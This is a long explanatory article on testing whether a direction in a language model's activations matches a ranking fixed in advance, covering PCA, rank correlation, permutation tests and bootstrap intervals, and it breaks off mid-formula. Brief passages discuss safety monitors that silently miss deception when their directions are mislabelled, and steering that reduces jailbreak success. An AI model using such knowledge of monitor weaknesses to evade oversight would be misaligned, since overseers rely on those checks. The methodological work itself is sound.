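# Testing a concept direction against a ranking known in advance: rank correlation, permutation tests and correction for the choice of layer

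## Concept directions, layers and rankings fixed in advance

A concept direction is a line through the space of a neural network's internal activity along which some concept appears to vary, such as from unpleasant to pleasant emotion, small to large, or liberal to conservative. Researchers who find such a direction have to decide what to call it. They can check the name by taking items whose order on the concept is already known, measuring where each item falls along the direction, and comparing the two orders. Rank correlation measures how closely the orders agree, and a permutation test estimates how often shuffled labels would agree as closely. Both methods are old, but language models add a problem because they have dozens of layers to search. An analyst who reports only the best layer has had dozens of opportunities to find a close match by chance.

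### Activations, layers and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a long list of numbers attached to it, its activations. Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with openly available weights, has 46 layers and 4,608 numbers per token at each of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the computation as a running sum:

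h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the list after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is an update from the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, and m(ℓ) is an update from a small network that works on each token separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Since each layer adds its updates to this sum, the lists after neighbouring layers tend to be similar, though a concept that is easy to read in the middle layers may be hard to read in the early ones.

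A list h of 4,608 activations is a point in a space with 4,608 dimensions, and a direction v in that space is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the projection v·h, which measures how far the point lies along the direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, this number approximately measures how strongly a concept is present, and adding a multiple of v to the activations changes the model's behaviour to match. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) states the sign convention that positive values mean the concept is present and negative values mean its opposite is present, if it has one. Researchers work with directions because single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to label.

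The linear representation hypothesis holds for some concepts and fails for others. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim that it holds or fails means little unless it specifies the model, the layer, the concept and the data. They describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that predicted "black" or "white" for each square from the activations were only 62–75% accurate. When Nanda and colleagues kept the same activations but changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", accuracy reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

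### Why the name has to fit

Safety researchers use concept directions for monitoring and steering. In monitoring, they project a model's activations onto the direction while the model runs and watch for scores outside the normal range. In steering, they push the activations along the direction to get more or less of the concept. Both uses rely on the direction being labelled correctly. If a monitor labelled as a deception detector really tracked formal language, it would miss a casually worded lie, and nothing would signal the failure. Barez and colleagues list this among the silent failures of such tools, noting that a monitor can miss dangerous activity when its features do not reliably track the concepts they are supposed to represent.

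The mistake is easy to make because a direction can predict a concept through something else that varies with it, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a second problem, that directions which separate a concept very well can produce the opposite behaviour when researchers steer along them. Comparing a direction with a ranking helps only with the first problem. It can help to show that the label fits the order of the items, but it doesn't show what steering along the direction will do.

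### The Assistant Axis, named by inspection

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) shows how a direction usually gets its name. The researchers had three open models play 275 roles, such as a gamer, an oracle and a hive. In each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 answers. The researchers averaged each role's activations over the answers that stayed in role, then computed the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which these averages differ most.

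Lu and colleagues then looked at the roles at each end of PC1, and found bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. From this they hypothesised that PC1 measures distance from the Assistant, the helpful default character that developers train into chat models. The roles' positions on PC1 correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models, so the direction is clearly not a fluke of one network, but this agreement is little evidence that the label is right. On Gemma the five roles at one end were bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet and romantic, and the five at the other were engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner and forecaster. Someone who saw only those ten words might as reasonably have labelled the direction "artistic to technical". They acknowledged that the labelling gets looser for later components, and put question marks after their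 labels for the third.

The default Assistant's activations lay 3% of the way in from the end of the range on PC1, compared with 27% to 50% on the other leading components. For their later experiments, Lu and colleagues defined the axis as the difference between the Assistant's average and the average of the roles. They recommend this method because PC1 may not line up with the Assistant in every model. Keeping activations from falling below a set point on that axis cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without hurting performance on standard tests. These results support the axis's name beyond inspection, but nobody wrote down beforehand whether the gamer should land nearer to the Assistant than the oracle, or where the other 273 roles belonged. Such a ranking would have tested the name because it could have turned out wrong.

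### Rankings that the analyst cannot adjust

An external ranking supplies the missing prediction. It is an order of the items that is fixed before the analysis and comes from somewhere other than the model's activations. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, used two familiar orders to examine Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model: the digits 0 to 9 and a set of size adjectives running from "tiny" to "gigantic". Arithmetic settles the order of the digits, but the order of the adjectives is less certain. Singh's list begins "tiny, little, small", and another English speaker might put "small" before "little".

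For concepts without a natural order, researchers often use human ratings. Psychologists ask people to rate emotion words for valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated it is), and publish the averages as norms. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) compared directions in Gemma with norms that Russell and Mehrabian published in 1977. Those norms were published decades before Gemma existed, so the study's results could not have influenced them. However, they cover only 45 of the 171 emotions in the study, and an average rating does not show how the pleasantness of an emotion varies with the situation.

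A ranking can also come from people's behavior. Political scientists compute a score called DW-NOMINATE by fitting a statistical model to records of how every US legislator voted on every bill. It places each person between −1, most liberal, and 1, most conservative. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, took the scores of all 552 people associated with the Congress of 2019–2021. They chose that Congress because it ended before the Llama 2 models' training data did, so the data could include text about its members. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, used survey answers instead, measuring how differently 169 demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, had answered questions from the Pew Research Center. This gives a table of distances between groups instead of a single ranking, but it also comes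 from outside the model.

Where nobody has measured the concept, researchers assign levels themselves. This is the most flexible kind of external ranking and the easiest to skew. To test whether models separate social roles by scale, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, sorted 75 roles into five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent to national and global actors such as the president of the World Bank. A language model helped to draw up the list, and one of the researchers reviewed it. Qin and colleagues later gave the role descriptions to five raters who saw neither the original levels nor any results. The raters' consensus matched the original level for 88% of the roles and placed the other nine one level higher.

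### What makes a ranking external

Three conditions have to hold, and each can fail without anyone acting in bad faith.

The analyst must fix the ranking before the analysis. An analyst might rank emotion words by pleasantness, see "nostalgic" come out surprisingly high on the axis, and on reflection move it up the list. Nostalgia is arguably pleasant, so the change would have been reasonable before the analysis. Made afterwards, it means the ranking depends partly on the result it is supposed to test. Leaving out an item because it doesn't fit causes the same problem and is harder for a reader to spot.

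The ranking must also not derive from the model. An analyst who is short of human raters could have the model rate the emotion words and then compare its ratings with its activations. Agreement would show that the model's written answers are consistent with its internals, but not that either matches human judgement. Ratings from a different language model would be only partly independent, since the two models were probably trained on much of the same text. The blinded raters in the study by Qin and colleagues therefore matter more than a routine check would.

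Finally, the ranking must play no part in choosing the items or the prompts. Qin and colleagues had exactly 15 roles on each of their five levels, whereas their raters, who were not asked to keep the levels even, put 15, 11, 18, 12 and 19 roles on them. The original even split suggests that the levels guided the choice of roles, and such a list may favour clear cases over ones that are hard to place. One of the five prompt wordings also mentioned scale and time horizon when it assigned the role, which hinted at the property under study. But the average position still rose from level to level under every wording, including one that gave only the role's identity.

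Robbani's paper is an example of good documentation. Robbani chose six of the 66 possible pairs of attributes (age with party, education with income and so on) and built the survey data for them before computing any result. The paper reports that the six pairs rank between 7th and 44th by how many of their groups had enough respondents, so Robbani did not simply pick the best-populated pairs.

### Orders that run in a circle

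Some rankings meet all three conditions and are still poor targets for a single axis. The standard example is the months, whose order is undisputed. December is next to January, but a straight line puts the first and last items farthest apart.

Suppose a model places the twelve months in order, evenly spaced around a circle. Projecting the circle onto a line makes months on opposite arcs overlap, so even on the most favourable line, January gets the same score as June. The correlation between the scores and the numbers 1 to 12 is about 0.79 on that line and zero on a line at right angles to it. A model that represents the calendar perfectly could therefore produce any correlation from 0 to 0.79, depending on the line's direction.

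Singh found 0.41 for the months and takes the low figure as a sign that the order is cyclic. That may well be right, but a noisy linear order could also give 0.41. Lee and colleagues list two studies that give better evidence from other models. These studies found days of the week and months arranged in circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

### Null hypotheses and p-values

Even a good ranking will sometimes agree with a meaningless axis by luck. To judge how often, statisticians start with a null hypothesis, a precise statement of what the absence of an effect would mean. Here it is usually that the ranking has no connection with the items' positions on the axis. The p-value is the probability of getting agreement at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. For example, suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads, tosses it ten times and gets nine heads.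 A fair coin would give nine or more heads with probability of about 0.011, which is the p-value.

People often misread a p-value as the probability that the coin is fair, or as a measure of how biased it is. Many fields treat a p-value under 0.05 as worth reporting. At that threshold, about five of every hundred comparisons with no real effect will pass.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how testing many components and layers without correction can produce false positives. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis without correction for its many comparisons found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper reports a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with its weights set at random so that it could not have learned anything. The researchers gave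 it 300 sentences from film reviews and correlated each principal component at each layer with whether the sentence was positive. Some of these correlations had p-values below 0.05. A correction for the number of comparisons should remove them. But rejecting a null hypothesis rules out only that hypothesis, and the paper warns of harder cases in which an effect easily beats chance yet is no larger than the same effect in a randomised network.

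To judge a claim that an axis matches a ranking, a reader needs to know how closely the two orders agree, whether chance could produce that much agreement with so few items, and how many places the analyst searched before choosing the one in the paper. The headline number often doesn't reflect that search. Singh's correlation of 0.81 for the digits is on the second principal component, because zero is far from the other digits on the first. Robbani reports searching 1,089 locations inside one model.

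## Recovering the axis from item averages

To compare a direction with a ranking, the analyst needs each item's position along the direction. A common method is to average each item's activations into one list, then use principal component analysis (PCA), a technique from 1901, to find the direction along which those lists differ most. The analyst then measures where each item falls on that direction.

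### From texts to scores

The analyst first collects texts that express each item. These could be answers the model wrote while playing a social role, or short stories about someone who feels a given emotion. Singh instead ran each digit, month or adjective through the model without surrounding text.

The analyst then pools the activations of a text's tokens into one list, usually by averaging. The main alternative is to keep only the last token, since each token in these models draws only on the tokens before it, and only the last one has the whole text behind it. Singh averaged, so a word that splits, such as "Sept" plus "ember", contributed the mean of two lists. A second average, over texts, gives the item vector. If item i has m texts, and text j has T tokens with activations h(i,j,t), then

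g(i,j) = (1/T) Σₜ h(i,j,t)

x(i) = (1/m) Σⱼ g(i,j)

Next the analyst subtracts the grand mean, which is the average of all n item vectors:

c(i) = x(i) − (1/n) Σₖ x(k)

The item vectors have a lot in common because they all come from the same layer of the same model processing similar English text. Subtracting the grand mean removes the common part and leaves how each item differs from the average.

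Some analysts also remove nuisance directions, which carry something irrelevant, such as the difference between dialogue and narration. If q is a nuisance direction of length 1, replacing c(i) with c(i) − (q·c(i))q sets every item's position along q to zero. This also removes any part of the concept that lies along q, so which directions to remove is a judgement call. The analyst should therefore choose these directions before comparing anything with the ranking.

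The n centred vectors then become the rows of a table C, with one column per activation, and the analyst computes its singular value decomposition:

C = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. S holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, which measure how far the items spread along each direction. The variance along vₖ is λₖ = sₖ²/(n − 1), an eigenvalue of the items' covariance matrix. The first direction, v₁, is PC1, and no other direction spreads the items more widely. An item's score is its projection:

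z(i) = v₁·c(i)

### How close the items come to a line

Two numbers describe how much of the variation lies along one direction. The first is PC1's share of the variance:

share = λ₁ / Σₖ λₖ

The second is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the variation effectively occupies:

PR = (Σₖ λₖ)² / Σₖ λₖ²

The participation ratio is 1 if all the variance lies on one component and 5 if it is spread evenly over five. Unlike PC1's share of the variance, it also depends on how the remaining variance is distributed. If PC1 has half the variance, the participation ratio is 2 when PC2 has the other half and about 3.6 when ten components split the other half equally.

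PC1's share of the variance and the participation ratio both depend on the number of items. Ten centred vectors have at most nine principal components, however many dimensions the activations have. Ten random points in a space with a thousand or more dimensions would give PC1 a little over 11% of the variance and a participation ratio a little under 9. A PC1 share of 35% is therefore well above chance for ten items. It would be unremarkable for four items, because they have at most three components and PC1 must account for at least a third of the variance.

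### An axis found without the ranking

None of these steps uses the external ranking, so swapping two items in it would not change the table C, the direction v₁ or any score.

PC1 is computed without the ranking, so it can't be fitted to it. This matters because there are usually far more activations than items. With 75 roles and 4,608 activations, there is almost certainly a direction that puts the roles in any given order, even alphabetical. A method that searches for a direction matching the ranking can therefore find one whether or not the model represents the concept. Using PC1 also simplifies the permutation test. The analyst can compute the PC1 scores once and compare them with thousands of shuffled rankings, whereas an axis built from labelled groups has to be rebuilt for every shuffle.

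The protection holds only if the analyst tests only PC1. An analyst who finds no match on PC1, then tries PC2 and PC3 and reports the best of the three, has used the ranking to choose the axis, so the test has to account for that search.

PC1 is the direction of greatest variation among these particular items, and that variation may have nothing to do with the concept.

### Arbitrary signs and close eigenvalues

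If v₁ spreads the items as widely as possible, so does −v₁. Which one the software returns is unrelated to the concept and can flip from one layer to the next. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) make the same point about politicians in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, where a component can recover their relative order but not which end is which. An analyst can use the absolute value of the correlation, or fix the sign with an anchor chosen in advance, for instance by requiring "joyful" to score above "miserable". The anchor uses a little of the ranking, so the test has to account for it.

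A more serious problem arises when the first two eigenvalues are close. The item vectors come from a limited number of texts, so the covariance matrix contains some error. Let E be that error, ‖E‖ its largest effect in any direction, and θ the angle between the PC1 that the analyst computes and the one that unlimited texts would give. A version of the Davis–Kahan theorem from Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, gives

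sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (λ₁ − λ₂)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the true eigenvalues. The possible tilt grows in proportion to the error and shrinks as the gap between the eigenvalues widens.

Suppose λ₁ is 10 and the error mixes the first two directions by 0.5. If λ₂ is 5, PC1 tilts by about 6 degrees. If λ₂ is 9, the same error tilts it by 22.5 degrees. If λ₂ is 9.9, the tilt is 42 degrees, and PC1 is almost an even blend of the two true directions.

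The bound is often too loose to be conclusive. When λ₂ is 9, it allows any angle, and *Matrix Perturbation* (2023) notes that in many applications the error is larger than the gap. A more useful check is to resample the texts within each item, recompute PC1 many times and report how far it moves.

Even when neither of the first two principal components has a stable direction, the plane containing them can be stable if the third eigenvalue is much smaller. In the extreme case, such as twelve months spaced evenly around a circle, the first two eigenvalues are exactly equal. Any line through the centre of the circle could then be PC1, and small errors determine which one the software returns and how well it matches the calendar. In studies of emotion, arousal appears on different components, so an analyst who checks only one component may miss it.

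### Norm, token frequency and outliers

Transformers often produce massive activations, a few enormous values at a few token positions, which can dominate PC1. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance across tokens in the middle layers of ten models.

To find out what this direction, PC1, tracked, Delisle and Tan took 65,535 token activations from 87 articles at layer 12 of the open model Pythia-1.4B. A token's position on PC1 correlated at about 0.9998 with the norm, or length, of its activation vector, so PC1 was little more than a measure of that length. The rank correlation between PC1's absolute value and token frequency had a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.55. For tokens at the start of a text, that correlation reversed to −0.62.

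A straight line fitted from PC1 to the logarithm of frequency explained only 0.2% of the variance when tested on other articles, while the activations with PC1 removed explained 93%. Deleting PC1 would therefore remove the norm problem but keep nearly all the information about frequency, which could then appear on the next component.

The size of the problem varies by layer. In the smaller Pythia-160M, PC1 explained 10% of the variance at the first layer, 93% a few layers later and 6% after the final normalisation. In randomly initialised copies, its share stayed at about 4–5% throughout. Comparing PC1 across layers may therefore mean comparing a measure of norm with something quite different.

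These figures are for single tokens. When tokens are averaged into item vectors, a massive token's contribution depends on the length of the text. If its value along some direction is 1,000, it adds 20 to the average of a 50-token text and 10 to that of a 100-token text. Subtracting the grand mean would remove this contribution if every text began with the same massive token and had the same length, but it doesn't when lengths differ. If a model gives longer answers as a president than as a parent, PC1 may order the roles by answer length and appear to match a ranking by social scale.

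Leaving out the first token often helps. In Llama-3.1-8B it cut PC1's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so correlating the scores with norm, text length and word frequency is also worthwhile. Singh's method could have the same problem, since a word fed to the model alone starts in the first position. Any effect of that position would be weaker for words split into two pieces than for words left whole. Singh does not report norms.

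A single unusual item can also dominate PC1. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, averaged activations by how deeply a token was nested inside brackets. PC1 held more than 90% of the variance among these averages in the middle and later layers. But in Gemma 2 2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in almost the same direction, while the average for depth 0 pointed in a different direction from all the others, so much of that variance may reflect only whether a token was inside brackets.

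Rank correlation limits the influence of an outlier but does not remove it. If one of ten items sits at the correct end and the other nine fall in random order, the correlation with the true order averages 0.27 instead of zero. The simplest check is to drop the item, recompute PC1 and see whether the rest stay in order.

### Order from smooth variation

PC1 can put items in order even when no direction in the space represents anything. One example is a random walk of 15 points in a space with many thousands of dimensions, where every step has the same length and a random direction. PCA will almost always place these points in order along PC1. PC1 explains about 61% of the variance, the participation ratio is about 2.5, and the correlation between PC1 score and position in the walk is about 0.99. This happens because neighbouring points are close together and the two ends are far apart, so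 the direction of greatest spread runs roughly from start to finish.

Statisticians call the pattern a horseshoe, after its shape on a plot of the first two components. Diaconis and colleagues analysed how 401 members of the US House voted on 669 roll calls in 2005. They measured the distance between two members by how often they disagreed, and compressed large distances so that mostly close neighbours mattered. For members spaced evenly along a left–right line, with x running from 0 to 1, they derived these approximate components:

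f₁(x) = sin(3.67(x − ½))

f₂(x) = cos(6.39(x − ½))

PC1 rises across nearly the whole line but turns back slightly over the last 7% at each end, so even here the order is not quite perfect. PC2 is high in the middle and low at both ends. An analyst who saw moderates at one end of PC2 and extremists at the other might call it "intensity", although the only variable in the model is position from left to right.

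They also compared the order recovered from the real votes with an outside rating, the share of 20 key votes on which each member took the liberal side, and the two mostly agreed. But Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, both Republicans, came 248th and 373rd respectively in the recovered order, although both had a rating of 15%. Each had taken the liberal side on three of the key votes, but never on the same one. The recovered order reflected which members voted together, which is related to ideology but not the same as it.

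Versions of this artefact also appear in other fields. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's finding that smooth signals produce wave-shaped components even when the data contain no waves. The slowest wave is half a cycle, which runs steadily from one end to the other and looks just like an ordered PC1. Later components have higher frequencies and explain less variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) uses this pattern to distinguish the artefact from structure that a network has learned. In genetics, neighbouring populations tend to be similar, and Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, warn that the resulting waves can obscure the traces of real migrations.

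Language has this kind of smoothness too. How often two months appear together in text depends on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved that such regularities shape word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) and account for the circle of months and the smooth curve of historical years. The geometry persisted at moderate embedding sizes even after they removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including one that places celestial objects on a sphere.

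In all these cases the order is real, and it means that items close together in the ranking have similar activations. It does not establish that the model has a single direction for the concept, and the similarity may come from another variable that happens to rise with the ranking.

### Why training might produce a line

Singh argues that a straight line is what training should produce when a model learns an order from comparisons. Suppose a model stores an embedding hᵢ for each of N items and judges which comes first from the projection sᵢ = w·hᵢ on a fixed direction w of length 1. Training shows it only neighbouring pairs and requires each item to beat the one before by a margin γ:

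sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ

Weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks a network's parameters at each step, favours the embeddings with the smallest total squared length. Each squared length has two parts, sᵢ² along w and the rest at right angles to it. Only the first part affects the comparisons, so the cheapest solution sets the second to zero and puts every item on one line. Minimising the sum of sᵢ² then leaves every gap exactly as wide as required:

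sᵢ = γ(i − (N − 1)/2), for i = 0 to N − 1

For 15 items and a margin of 1, the positions run from −7 to 7 in steps of 1, and PC1 recovers the order perfectly.

To test this, Singh trained one-layer transformers on neighbouring pairs from hidden orders of 10, 15 and 20 items and tested them on all the other pairs. With 15 items, the correlation between PC1 position and true rank was essentially random at first and reached 0.96. Without weight decay, the embeddings never formed a line.

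A random chain can reach 0.99, so the 0.96 alone is weak evidence for a line. The spacing is stronger evidence, because on PC1 a random chain bunches up at its ends, while Singh's items bunched in the middle and stretched at the ends. Singh attributes the stretching to end items having one neighbour instead of two. That can't be the whole explanation, because end items also have only one neighbour in the equal-spacing solution. Replacing the fixed margin with the loss Singh used does produce the stretching. That loss keeps falling as gaps widen, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Weight decay pulls every item towards the centre, and the middle gaps end up narrowest because they bear the combined pull on many items.

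The result also depends on when in training it is measured. Singh took the measurements when accuracy on unseen pairs peaked. After that, both accuracy and the line deteriorated, although weight decay stayed the same. The claim that weight decay favours the line does not easily explain this, and Singh's theory does not cover the dynamics of training.

The evidence from a full-sized language model is weaker. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the months reached a correlation of only 0.41, and the digits reached 0.81 on PC2 instead of PC1. Singh's layer-by-layer plots show the best absolute correlation among the first three components. Singh also fitted a linear predictor of rank to all but one of the items and tested it on the one left out. For the digits, its score fell below zero in some middle layers, which is worse than guessing the average rank every time. The directions for digits, months and sizes were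 nearly at right angles, so the model doesn't seem to use one general direction for order.

### Averages on a line, tokens off it

Bassi and Tomar looked for lines in the activations on tasks closer to ordinary text. Besides bracket depth, they examined the indentation of Python code, the row and column of a table cell, and the size of a number, rounded down to a power of ten. They averaged the activations for each value and ran PCA on the averages in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-4B. PC1 explained over 90% of the variance for bracket depth and table columns, but only about half for indentation in the two Gemma models.

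For number size, the item averages had no clear order on the leading components, and PC1 accounted for 40–62% of the variance. Yet a linear predictor trained on the full activations explained 54–69% of the variation in size on new examples, at each model's best layer. A failed match on PC1 is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

They also warn that averages can lie on a line even when single tokens do not. Suppose neighbouring items are 1 unit apart on PC1, and the scores of single texts vary around their item's average with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging 1,200 independent texts per item reduces the standard error to 0.29, so the averages will nearly always come out in the right order. But if we compare one text from each of two neighbouring items, their scores will be in the right order only about 53% of the time. An axis like that could match a ranking almost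 perfectly and still be useless for monitoring, where each text needs its own score.

To study single tokens rather than averages, Bassi and Tomar swapped parts of the activations between tokens with different labels. For indentation in Gemma 2 9B, a linear classifier identified the level correctly 95% of the time. Swapping the top three components of the averages cut its accuracy to 28%, while swapping three random directions barely changed it. Those components therefore carry information about single tokens, but the experiment tested all three together, so it does not show that tokens fall in order along PC1.

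## Measuring agreement between scores and ranking

Once every item has a score, the analyst can rank the items by score and compare those ranks with the external ranking. For example, suppose the external ranking numbers six items 1 to 6, and their scores on the axis put them in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 5. The two rankings differ only in that two pairs of neighbours are swapped.

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

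Spearman's rho depends on how far each item has moved. If dᵢ is the difference between item i's two ranks and n is the number of items, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

In the example, items 3, 4, 5 and 6 are each off by one place, so the squared differences sum to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.886.

Kendall's tau depends on pairs of items. If C pairs come in the same order in both rankings and D pairs come in opposite orders, then

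τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Six items make 15 pairs. The axis reverses two of them (3 with 4, and 5 with 6), so τ = (13 − 2)/15 = 0.733. Tau is easier to put into words because (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs in the right order, here 87%.

The same two orders gave a rho of 0.886 and a tau of 0.733, so a rho from one study can't be compared with a tau from another. A single large error also lowers rho more than tau, because rho squares the differences in rank. If the axis had put item 1 last and kept the other five in order, rho would be 0.14 and tau 0.33.

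### Ties

Scores along an axis almost never tie, but external rankings often do, especially when they consist of a few levels. The usual rule gives tied items the average of the places they occupy, so two items that share second and third place both get 2.5. The short formula for rho is then no longer exact. The analyst should instead compute the ordinary correlation coefficient on the ranks, which is how statisticians define rho in the first place. For tau, a version called tau-b shrinks the denominator:

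τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − Tₓ)(N − Tᵧ))

Here N is the number of pairs, and Tₓ and Tᵧ are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking.

Ties in the external ranking can raise an axis's correlation with it. Suppose the ranking of the six items had only three levels, with items 1 and 2 on the lowest, 3 and 4 on the middle and 5 and 6 on the highest. Both of the axis's errors would then fall within a level and no longer count, and rho would rise from 0.886 to 0.956. This is the maximum, because untied scores can't match a tied ranking exactly. For 75 roles on five equal levels, as in the study by Qin and colleagues, the maximum is 0.98 for rho and 0.90 for tau-b.

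### Why not Pearson's correlation

Pearson's correlation, the ordinary coefficient, uses the values themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line. If the six items have ratings of 1 to 6 and evenly spaced scores, Pearson's correlation is also 0.886. If 20 is then added to both the ratings and the scores of items 5 and 6, the order stays the same and the axis makes the same two errors, so rho and tau do not change, but Pearson's correlation rises to 0.997.

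A single outlying item can inflate Pearson's correlation. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, simulated 19 uncorrelated points and added a twentieth. Pearson's correlation rose as they moved that point further from the others. They advise reviewers to be wary of any correlation published without a scatterplot.

Ranks also have a drawback, because they discard the spacing between scores. Swapping two neighbouring items with scores of 3.00 and 3.01 lowers rho as much as swapping two neighbours whose scores are far apart, even though the first swap may be just noise.

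### Group averages and single items

Average scores can rise from one group of items to the next even when the individual items are poorly ordered, so this rise, which researchers often report, is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose nine items fall into three groups, with positions along the axis of 1, 5 and 7 for the low group, 2, 4 and 9 for the middle group, and 3, 6 and 8 for the high group. The averages rise from 4.3 to 5.0 to 5.7, but the rho between group and position is only 0.21, and only 59% of pairs of items from different groups are in the right order. If scores were unrelated to the groups, three averages would still rise in order by chance about one time in six.

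The opposite problem arises when the groups are far apart. Suppose the external ranking covers ten emotion words, with items 1 to 5 unpleasant and 6 to 10 pleasant, and the axis puts them at these positions:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position on axis | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

Every pleasant word is above every unpleasant one. Inside each group, rho and tau are exactly zero, but over all ten words rho is 0.76 and tau is 0.56. With two equal groups of any size and a random order inside each, rho averages at least 0.75. So a rho of 0.75 for valence is about what you would expect from an axis that separates good from bad and contains no finer information. With five equal groups in the right order, and again a random order inside each, rho averages about 0.96.

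Using ranks does not help here, because the problem can arise whenever the groups don't overlap. The analyst can also create the gap accidentally by choosing clearly pleasant and clearly unpleasant words and leaving out those in between. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* notes that merging data from different conditions can deflate a correlation as well as inflate it.

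Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, show how the parts combine. Let Bₓ and Bᵧ be the shares of the variance in each set of ranks that lie between groups. Then, approximately,

ρ_total ≈ ρ_between √(BₓBᵧ) + ρ_within √((1 − Bₓ)(1 − Bᵧ))

In the ten-word example, both shares are 0.76, the between-group correlation is 1 and the within-group correlation is 0, so the total is 0.76. If both shares were 0.5, a between-group correlation of 1 and a within-group correlation of −1 would give a total of 0. Tu and colleagues compute the between-group part from group medians because averages are sensitive to outliers.

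Robbani found a similar effect when comparing distances between demographic groups. At layer 17, subtracting the average activation raised the pooled correlation with the survey from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered the correlation within all three attribute pairs Robbani checked, for instance from 0.455 to 0.375 for age with party. Robbani attributed the pooled gain to differences in scale between the attribute pairs, and relied on the within-pair figures.

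Anyone who reports a rho over grouped items should therefore also report the within-group rho. For five items in random order, rho has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the value from a single group of five is very noisy, and it is better to average the within-group values over many groups.

### Bootstrap intervals

A rho of 0.886 from six items is much less certain than the same rho from sixty. The bootstrap is a common way to estimate this uncertainty. The analyst draws n items at random from the original n, with replacement, so some items can appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst recomputes rho on the drawn items, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

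Six items have only 46,656 possible draws, few enough to enumerate. The 95% interval runs from 0.20 to 1.00, which mostly shows that six items are too few for a precise estimate. The upper end is 1 because 29% of the draws omit at least one member of each swapped pair, leaving the remaining items in perfect order. The lower end comes from draws made up almost entirely of one swapped pair.

The Fisher transformation, a standard approximation for Pearson's correlation, gives a similar interval, which narrows as the number of items grows. For an observed correlation of 0.886, the interval is 0.26 to 0.99 with six items, 0.73 to 0.95 with 20, and 0.80 to 0.94 with 45.

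Some methods of turning bootstrap draws into an interval perform better than others. In simulations with 50 pairs of counts and a true correlation of 0.75, *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) found that intervals from the percentile method described above contained the true value 94.3% of the time, close to the intended 95%, compared with 91.3% for the basic method. *Resampling Procedures with Empirical Beta Copulas* (2019) tested a version of the bootstrap that draws from a smoothed form of the data instead of repeating items. For Spearman's rho, its intervals were more conservative than those from the ordinary bootstrap and about the same length.

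The sample size n is the number of items, regardless of how many texts contribute to each item's score. Makin and Orban de Xivry illustrate this with ten people measured twice. With ten independent points, a Pearson correlation has to exceed 0.63 to reach a p-value of 0.05. Incorrectly treating the 20 measurements as independent lowers that threshold to 0.44. An analyst who correlated thousands of single texts with the ranks of ten emotions, counting each text as a separate item, would make the same mistake on a larger scale.

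Resampling items assumes that they are a sample from a larger set, as 45 emotion words might be a sample of all emotion words. The digits 0 to 9 are the whole set, so it makes more sense to resample the texts or prompts used for each digit and recompute the axis each time. This shows how much the order could have changed because of noise in the activations.

### The ceiling set by noise

Even an axis that matched the concept perfectly would not reach a correlation of 1 with noisy human ratings. To see how high it could get, write each measurement as a true value plus an error:

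x = x₀ + e

y = y₀ + f

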